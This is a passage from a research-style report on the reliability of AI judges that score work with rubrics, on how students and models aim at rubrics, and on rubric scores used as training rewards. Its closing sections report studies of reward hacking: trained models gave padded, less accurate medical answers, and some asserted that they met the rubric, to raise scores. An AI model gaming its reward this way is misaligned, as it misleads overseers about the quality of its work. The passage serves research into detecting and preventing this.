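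Explaining a verdict before giving it can affect the verdict. Pan and colleagues tested this on a sample of their items, with a separate call for each item. Asking for an explanation first raised balanced accuracy from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. However, the explanation could still omit something that influenced the verdict, such as the length of the response.

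Teachers can test an AI's rationales by editing essays, without access to the model's internals. If missing evidence is the stated reason for a low score, adding relevant evidence should raise the score. Teachers can also add spelling mistakes without changing the argument. If the argument score falls and the only reason given is weak reasoning, the new rationale omits the real cause. Because scores can vary between runs, teachers should repeat the test on several essays and score each version more than once.

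## How rubric wording, order and grouping affect AI scores

An AI's score for a criterion should depend only on what the criterion means and how well the work meets it. If a teacher moves the evidence row above the argument row, or rewrites "answers the main objection" as "responds to the main objection", an essay's scores shouldn't change.

Judge models sometimes change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so a fair test of rewording needs a baseline. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared verdicts on the same responses before and after editors revised the criteria. Verdicts changed for 17.7% of the criteria with new wording, but also for 7.3% of those with identical wording.

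The new wording must also keep the old meaning, and some of these edits changed it. In a case of acute chest pain, the unedited rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses met that item. After editors adapted the item to Japan, 48 met it, as should happen when the requirement itself changes.

### Rewording the criteria

In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash score ten US history exam essays with three versions of a rubric. About 74% of the models' scores exactly matched the experts' when the rubric used the exam board's own wording. On a scale from 0 to 6, the models' average was 0.2 points above the experts' when the rubric used affirming language and 1.2 points below when it emphasised deficiencies.

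Ten essays is a very small sample, and the rewording may have changed more than the tone. Pol and Xie used software to check that the versions were similar in meaning, but this can miss a change in strictness. An essay that would pass under "explains some of the causes" might fail under "does not fully explain the causes". The experts scored the essays with the original rubric, so we also can't tell whether people would have marked more harshly with the negative version.

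In a larger experiment that also included people, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote each judging instruction in five ways and gave them to five models, using 12 collections of dialogues, answers and summaries. Agreement across the five phrasings, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the models received the same prompt five times. Ten human annotators who worked from the same varied phrasings reached 0.80.

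The models were most consistent in judging whether an answer followed from the evidence provided (0.69) and least consistent in judging the overall quality of a reply in a dialogue (0.26). Some of the phrasings weren't quite equivalent. For example, requiring a reply to be "clear and easy to comprehend" sounds a little stricter than requiring it to be "understandable". The baseline depends heavily on the temperature, the setting for randomness. Subasic and colleagues kept it near zero. At 0.7, agreement between five runs of one prompt was only 0.39, about as low as agreement between the five phrasings.

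In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) made the wordings more closely equivalent by changing only the grammar. They wrote each of 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in a support chat in four ways: as a requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a rule with a condition, and a rule with an equivalent exception. When a model's verdicts on two equivalent items differ, at least one must be wrong, so researchers can detect the error without knowing the right answer.

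Six inexpensive models from 2025 and 2026 changed their verdict in 11% to 15% of such pairs. If a model changes its verdict in 14% of pairs, at least 7% of its verdicts must be wrong, because at least one of the two verdicts in each changed pair is wrong. The real error rate could be much higher, since a model can also give the same wrong verdict twice.

One of the Korean items required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In one dialogue where the counsellor did summarise, Claude Haiku 4.5 noted the summary in its explanation but returned the verdict "violated", so it had applied the double negative backwards. The odds of models disagreeing with each other were 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception items as for plain requirements. Rubric writers can avoid much of this by saying what the work should do. HealthBench items such as "Fails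 to direct the user to call emergency help" also create a double negative when the right verdict is "not met".

This weakness varies a lot between models. On short dialogues written for the test, the inexpensive models changed their verdict in 3% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model and the language of the rubric. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that reasoned before answering, changed its verdict in 0% to 3.5% of pairs. But Claude wrote all the items, and no person checked that the paired versions meant the same thing.

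### Changing the answer instead of the rubric

Scores should also stay the same when a student's answer changes in irrelevant ways. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open-weight model, grade short science answers and then altered versions of them. Paraphrasing had almost no effect. Typos and extra words lowered accuracy, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

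Software chose the synonyms at random, so this result may not mean that the model's scoring depends on particular words. Deng and colleagues checked two answers that the model had wrongly rejected and found that the replacement had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. "Strength" can often replace "force" in everyday English, but not in physics. The paraphrases are probably the better test, and the model did well on those.

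Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, altered AI responses in ways that ought to lower their scores. They negated sentences, deleted them at random or added irrelevant ones, on HealthBench and on WildBench, which uses requests from real users. Scores on both benchmarks fell sharply after negation. Irrelevant additions affected scores much less, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before a score fell by 25%.

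If no item in a rubric penalises padding, a judge that applies the items faithfully should not change the score when padding is added. An unchanged score may therefore reflect a missing criterion rather than an error by the judge.

### The number, order and numbering of levels

Deng and colleagues also varied how many labels the model could choose from. It matched the human label 76% of the time when the choices were "correct" and "incorrect", and 57% of the time when there were five labels. Chance matches are less likely with more labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they are categories rather than steps on a scale, and we can learn little from this result about whether a model can tell five levels of evidence apart.

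The order in which a prompt lists the levels of a rating scale can affect which level a model picks, and no single order is safe for every model because their preferences differ. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated five levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. A model with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the level listed last 31% of the time and the level listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B preferred the first position (28%), and GPT-OSS 120B had almost no preference.

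Xu and colleagues then ranked four candidate texts per prompt, once with the rubric levels in the usual order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top candidate differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties may explain part of this, because a fixed order tends to give whole-number scores, so two candidates often tie, and averaging separates them. That would help explain why the top candidate changed for 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS 120B.

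The order of the criteria also affects scores when a model scores them all in one call. Xu and colleagues found a detectable effect in 58 of 60 tests. A criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between its highest- and lowest-scoring positions in the list, and by 0.8 in the most extreme case. A school that reordered its rubric could therefore see its average marks change even if the quality of its students' work stayed the same.

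The numbers assigned to rubric levels also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers but kept each level's description, then converted the scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals better than a repeat run did, and every judge was affected to some degree. People would probably also make mistakes on a scale where 1 is the best mark, and rubric writers can avoid such scales. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends labelling levels with letters or Roman numerals, listing them from best to worst and, where possible, including an answer that deserves full marks. Xu and colleagues found that different models are biased towards different positions, so the advice about order needs checking on each model.

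### Whether longer rubrics help

Detailed descriptors take a lot of work to write, and the evidence that models need them is mixed. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models (all since replaced) score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. The prompt contained either the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or only the instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5.

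For three of the four models, agreement with experts was almost the same with the full rubric as with the summary, within 0.01 on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and was higher with either than with no rubric. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, became more lenient and less accurate as the rubric got longer. Prompts with the full rubric were about 60% longer than those with the summary.

The expert ratings had only three levels (low, medium and high), so a rubric that helped a model make finer distinctions would have shown little benefit. Language models have also already learned a good deal about writing quality, and detail may matter more when it supplies information the model lacks. In *Grade Like a Human* (2024), detailed criteria helped with questions that the model couldn't answer correctly on its own, while for easier questions its general knowledge was enough to judge students' answers.

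*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria made LLM judges less sensitive to prompt wording but improved reliability only marginally.

### Scoring several criteria in one call

Joint scoring, with all the criteria in a single call, is cheaper than separate scoring, with one call for each. But it puts other criteria in front of the model while it decides about any one of them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term rubric interference for cases where these other criteria change the verdict, and describes four tests for it:

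| Test | What changes |
|---|---|
| Expansion | The judge scores an item alone, then together with the rest of the rubric |
| Subsetting | The judge scores an item in a small group, then in a larger group that includes the small one |
| Reordering | The same items appear in a different order |
| Unrelated items | Items written for other conversations join the list |

The response and the item under test stay the same throughout, so the verdict should too.

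On HealthBench, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of items whether it scored them separately or jointly, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because each conversation had up to ten items, and one changed verdict made the whole conversation a mismatch. If each item independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all the verdicts would match in 38% of conversations with eight items (0.887⁸) and 30% of those with ten (0.887¹⁰).

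The results for smaller groups follow this arithmetic closely. The last column shows what we would expect if changes struck items independently:

| Items scored together | Items with the same verdict | Conversations with all verdicts the same | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 35% | 37% |

The changes were therefore spread over many conversations rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. Scoring an item with just one other changed about a tenth of the verdicts, and larger groups changed little more, so splitting a long checklist into shorter ones would not have helped much here. It would have helped on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with items scored from 0 to 4. There, the average gap between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two items scored together to 0.36 with eight.

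Random variation can't explain most of this. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed on at least 98% of verdicts, and at 98% agreement, all ten items would match about 82% of the time. The 36% comes from only 50 test conversations, however, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

The effect of the other items' content is less clear. Scoring items together instead of separately left 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts unchanged, shuffling the same items left 90.0% unchanged, and adding unrelated items left 89.2% unchanged. Because these figures are so close, an item's position in the list may affect its verdict as much as the content of the other items does.

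### What the remedies gain and cost

Scoring each item in a separate call removes this interference and any effect of the order of the criteria. Pan and colleagues also found separate calls more accurate than a single pass over the whole checklist, although in the RAND comparison GPT-4.1 did slightly better on biology answers with the whole rubric in one call. But separate calls are significantly slower and more expensive, as Pan and colleagues point out. They also don't remove the effects of an item's wording or the order of its levels.

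Another approach still scores all items together but trains the model to reach the verdicts it would reach if it scored each item separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes a method in which the model writes an analysis of every item in one pass. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each analysis while seeing only the relevant item, and training moves the model's word probabilities closer to the copy's. On ResearchQA, this raised the share of responses with fully matching scores from 22% to 59% for the smallest Qwen model and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, the share for Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%.

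This training requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. It also lengthens the output, which offsets some of the saving from joint scoring. Qwen3-32B's evaluations on HealthBench grew from an average of 466 tokens to 762.

The method treats the separate verdict as correct, but it may not be. Before training, the smallest Qwen model's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model and the benchmark's original judge, 77.3% of the time, while its separate verdicts agreed 72.9% of the time. Training made the two kinds of verdict more consistent, partly by changing joint verdicts that had matched GPT-4.1's, and joint agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. The test set had at most 500 verdicts, so chance may have contributed to the drop, and GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. For the other three models, joint agreement with GPT-4.1 rose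 slightly.

An AI judge that sees several rubric items together can detect contradictions between its verdicts. For example, HealthBench's haemophilia case has one item for telling the user to call for help and another for failing to do so.

Developers can also fix the scoring steps and require evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had a language model turn each rubric into a 20-item checklist, which they then locked and reused for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supports its decisions with quotations, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the text. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores on 7,421 argumentative essays shows how much each part contributed:

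| Method | QWK |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring with the rubric | 0.46 |
| Direct scoring, adjusted to the human scale | 0.54 |
| Full method | 0.71 |
| Full method without the locked checklist | 0.68 |
| Full method without quotations | 0.68 |
| Full method without matching the spread of human scores | 0.66 |

About a third of the gain over direct scoring came from the adjustment alone, which any school with 200 marked essays could apply to an ordinary prompt. Requiring quotations probably helps a little. Removing that requirement lowered agreement on these essays by less than the margin of error, but it also lowered agreement on all three of the other datasets. Agreement stayed relatively stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or reversed its order.

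Quotations may do more to help a teacher check a mark than to improve the mark itself. But they prove only that the words are in the essay, so a judge could accurately quote the figure that the student invented about shops in a neighbouring town. A judge also can't quote something that is missing, such as an answer to an objection. The full method used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking a vague or incomplete rubric preserves its faults.

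Asking for an explanation before the verdict is a less demanding fixed step because it requires only extra output. In Han and Kim's experiment, it raised agreement (kappa) between models from different companies from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rubrics and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. However, the double-negative example shows that a model can give a correct explanation and still reach the wrong verdict.

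Averaging scores across wordings or orders treats the choice between them as noise. In the experiment by Subasic and colleagues, using all five phrasings took five times as much computation as using one, while a selective version took about twice as much and achieved 86% of the full robustness. For the order of levels, Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging improved the correlation with human scores. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, because the model mostly repeated its answer. The improvement was small. Ten different orders raised the correlation by at most 0.08 over ten repeats of one order, and for some models there was no detectable increase.

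Disagreement could show which verdicts need a second look, but averaging hides it. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had panels of models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the answers or changed the rubric to see whether the preference held. They combined this with two measures of uncertainty to rank the panel's decisions by risk. On one large collection of chatbot answers, the majority vote was wrong 34% of the time overall, but 20% of the time in the half ranked as safest. With simpler measures of uncertainty, the error rate in the safest half was 22% to 25%, so the extra runs produced a modest gain.

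Deng and colleagues tried a version of this for grading. They ran the model ten times on each science answer and accepted a grade only if enough of the runs agreed, leaving the rest for a person. With two labels, a stricter threshold raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but cut the share of answers the model graded from 98.2% to 85.6%. With five labels, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the model graded only 54% of the answers. At that setting, a teacher would pay for ten runs per answer and mark nearly half the answers by hand, and more than a third of the model's grades would still be wrong.

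## What happens when students or models aim at the rubric

Once scores matter, students learn what earns marks and AI developers train models to produce it. This changes the work being scored and can make a good rubric a worse measure. The report so far has mostly considered changes to the rubric or the rater, with the work staying the same.

### From measure to target

Suppose the teacher hands out the car essay rubric before the class starts writing. One student had planned to spend an evening finding out how much of the traffic is delivery vans. The rubric has no row for originality, so the student spends the evening on the shopkeepers' objection instead. The essay scores higher, but the class loses its most interesting argument.

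Handing out the rubric can also change what a score reveals about a student. In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 40 argue well. Before they see the rubric, 30 of these 40 answer an objection in their essays, as do 6 of the other 60, so 83% of the essays that answer an objection (30 of 36) come from strong arguers. Then the teacher hands out the rubric with a sample paragraph that answers an objection, and 38 of the strong arguers and 48 of the others include a similar paragraph. Now only 44% of the essays that answer an objection (38 of 86) come from strong arguers, close to the 40% expected from picking essays at random. This happens even though the rubric's wording is the same and raters may agree on every score.

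The 48 students may have learned to answer objections, in which case the rubric has helped to teach a skill, even though the criterion no longer separates strong arguers from weak ones. Or they may have learned only to imitate the sample paragraph, so that their scores rose without the skill. The teacher could find out which by setting a new topic on which the sample is no help.

The second case is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less trustworthy once people aim at it.

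### Criteria compliance

Harry Torrance used the phrase "criteria compliance" to describe students working to satisfy the criteria instead of learning. The phrase comes from a study of colleges, workplaces and adult education in England and Wales, *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley and colleagues, 2005). The researchers interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, observed assessment in practice and collected questionnaires from 260 learners.

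The researchers concluded that clearer criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. But tutors also coached students for exams, had them redraft assignments repeatedly and asked leading questions while observing trainees at work. The researchers feared that so much help removed the challenge of learning, and warned in their report that assessment "may come completely to dominate the learning experience". Two years later, the abstract of Torrance (2007), *Assessment as learning?*, based on the same study, described this as having already happened.

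Interviews and observations are good evidence that tutors coach students towards the criteria, but much weaker evidence that students learn less as a result. Showing that would require a comparison with similar students who had no explicit criteria. The 2005 report also blames the pressure on colleges to produce results, which fits Panadero and Jonsson's reply that high stakes, rather than rubrics, cause such distortions.

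Mabry's *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) argues that standardisation makes the scoring of writing tests more reliable, but that good writing requires individual expression. It cites other research in which writing that complied with the rubric tended to score higher but was "vacuous". This is the best-known evidence for the argument, and Alfie Kohn repeats it in his essay *The Trouble with Rubrics*.

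*How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* examined the prompts, time limits, criteria and scored sample papers of US school tests, and similarly concluded that most of the tests seemed designed to reward poor thinking. This is evidence about what the tests rewarded, but time limits alone might explain some of the shallow writing.

### When rubrics help students learn

Experiments on learning with rubrics give a more favourable picture. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, build on a 2023 meta-analysis in which students who used rubrics outperformed comparison groups by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Results varied widely, so the researchers examined 15 of the better studies to find out why. These contained 40 effect sizes, with an average of 0.49. Five of the studies show the range:

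| Students and task | How they used the rubric | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students, essays | Watched teachers demonstrate how to assess and revise drafts with rubrics and sample essays | 0.92 to 1.62 |
| Elementary pupils, essays | Underlined key phrases in the rubric, marked the matching evidence in their drafts, then revised | 0.66 to 0.99 |
| Undergraduates, online discussions | Could open a rubric through a link, with no instruction | −0.18 to 0.12 |
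| Fourth-grade pupils, science answers | Learned to use the rubric, received feedback and revised | −0.07 and −0.05 |
| Elementary and middle-school pupils, stories | Assessed each other's drafts with a rubric that younger pupils found hard to read | −0.25 and −0.16 |

In the successful studies, someone explained the rubric and how to use it, and students then produced work, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and revised it. Handing out a rubric without these steps had less effect.

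But those two features aren't enough. By the review's classification, three of the six least successful studies also included explanation, feedback and revision. In two of these, the researchers blame rubrics that left out scientific knowledge. The fourth-grade pupils had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals, but their rubric covered scientific words, completeness, the number of details and whether the answer made sense. A pupil could work hard on all four without learning how sugar dissolves. Jonsson and colleagues advise treating their findings as hypotheses because many of the studies described the teaching only briefly.

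The review doesn't settle whether students who made these gains did worse on qualities outside the rubric as a result. To find out, researchers would have to score students' work on something the rubric omits, such as originality, and compare it with work by students who never saw the rubric. None of the review's eight guiding questions covered this. In one of the science studies, the same rubric was used for both teaching and assessment, so the scores couldn't have shown such a loss. Torrance's interviews couldn't measure it either. The review does mention a different possible drawback, citing a 2017 meta-analysis in which students who had used rubrics reported less confidence in their abilities than those who hadn't.

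### Rubric scores as training rewards

AI developers can aim at a rubric much more directly than students can. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or coding, but not medical advice or an essay, so developers use a rubric score as the reward for those tasks.

Gunjal and colleagues describe this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They prompt a language model to turn a question and a reference answer into weighted criteria of four types. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes.

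In a typical set-up, the model being trained writes eight answers to each question and a judge model scores each answer against the rubric. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over 300 rounds of 64 questions each, the judge scores more than 150,000 answers. The model being trained doesn't have to see the rubric, because whatever the judge rewards gradually becomes more common.

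A model trained this way learns nothing from the rubric when all eight answers to a question get the same score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps of training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions. On those questions, the rubric could no longer separate better answers from worse ones, as in the class where nearly everyone answers an objection. Some answers also included claims that they were correct or met the rubric, and scores fell when the researchers had a judge regrade them without rewarding such claims.

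### Higher scores and worse answers

A rising rubric score could mean that a model is improving or exploiting the rubric, so researchers need a separate check on the quality of its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now outdated model, on about 12,500 medical questions. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared its answers from before and after training. They picked the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

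Ratings on a seven-point scale help explain the reversal:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and about 9% to correctness and things it should avoid. The trained model met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. AI judges preferred the untrained model, and length bias probably doesn't explain this, because AI judges often favour long answers.

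*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with a newer small model, Qwen3-4B. After training, its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

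The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. In the car essay, the equivalent would be a rubric that gave many points for each statistic mentioned and deducted almost none for a missing conclusion.

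The harm was not universal. The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task, measured appropriateness in each, and had two judge models compare answers from before and after training without a rubric:

| Task | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
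| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model on writing, the task closest to the car essays. The researchers don't know why its writing improved. On science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts, so at least one is a poor measure of quality.

The two papers disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise qualities that the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a bad decision with many easy items. The paper tested this by keeping the medical criteria word for word but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met. The score on the consensus criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score raised it to 36.7,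 while limiting the model to shorter answers raised it only to 27.1.

Adding up points therefore seems to cause some of the damage. But neither change recovered even half of the loss, so missing criteria and other causes could account for much of it.

Qualities inside the rubric can suffer too. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell consistently while the total rose, a decline that a developer who looked only at the total would miss. Models favoured the dimensions that many criteria covered.

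The evidence is still thin. The main experiments used small models and relied on AI judges for the second assessment. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as people agree with each other, but this doesn't show that doctors would prefer the same answers overall. They also trained each model only once per set-up, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

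### One judge for everyone

When many people share the marking, some of their errors cancel out. Suppose raters mark second-language writers too low by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between raters. If 20 raters each take a random share of the essays, the average penalty for these writers will usually be between 0.1 and 0.3 points (the standard error is 0.4 / √20 = 0.09). If one rater marks everyone, the penalty could easily be 0.6 points on every essay by a second-language writer.

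Only the differences between raters cancel, however. The average penalty of 0.2 remains however many raters there are.

With a single judge model, a student's score doesn't depend on which rater happens to get the essay, and a school can measure a constant error and correct for it. But a trick that exploits that error can raise the score of every essay that uses it, whereas a trick that works on only one of 20 raters helps only the essays that rater scores.

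Training can also make the judge's errors more common. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how often all three stronger models disagreed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the two judges had agreed with the stronger models on 83% and 92% of medical criteria respectively, so a gap that looked modest on ordinary answers became much more serious once a model was learning from the verdicts. If a developer worked out a correction for the judge's errors at the start of training, it would soon be out of date.

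A second judge can reveal these errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than DeepSeek did. The share of the physicians' criteria on which it passed answers that DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.

Even unrelated judges can make similar kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same. Across both judges, 36% of these errors involved accepting part of a requirement as the whole, 35% involved crediting something the answer only implied, and 29% involved accepting something merely related. The two judges may still have erred on different answers, as the strongest judges that Peng and colleagues tested mostly did. If so, using both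 would help.

### Whether writing becomes more alike

If everyone writes for the same rubric and the same judge, their writing might become more uniform. Mabry's objection to standardised writing suggests this, and the medical models' shift towards long, exhaustive answers is consistent with it. But these results concern quality and length, not variety. Equal scores don't show that texts are similar either, because two essays can reach level 4 in every row with opposite positions and different arguments.

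A direct test would measure how similar essays on the same question are before and after students or models start aiming at a rubric. It would also need a comparison group that practised just as much without the rubric, since any shared teaching could make essays more alike. Some convergence would be welcome, such as fewer essays without evidence. It would be harmful if it narrowed the range of positions, arguments and styles among essays of similar quality.

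### Making the target harder to exploit

Some remedies change the rubric during learning. Campbell and Bokhove suggest a "disappearing rubric," in which the teacher removes parts of the rubric over the school year as students absorb the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar in AI training by leaving out randomly selected criteria at each step. Neither method can add a quality that was missing from the full rubric.

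*RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training. The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* worked better when the researchers also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This version scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the conversation-specific ones, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for ordinary rubric training. The untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria, scoring 54.1 with answers about a third as long. The groups' scores are still added together, so including extra material still earns points.

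Developers can also stop training before the damage grows, but they may not be able to judge when to stop from the training judge's score. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, its scores kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The check can't detect qualities that the rubric omits, though, because both it and the stronger judges' scores depend on the same rubric.
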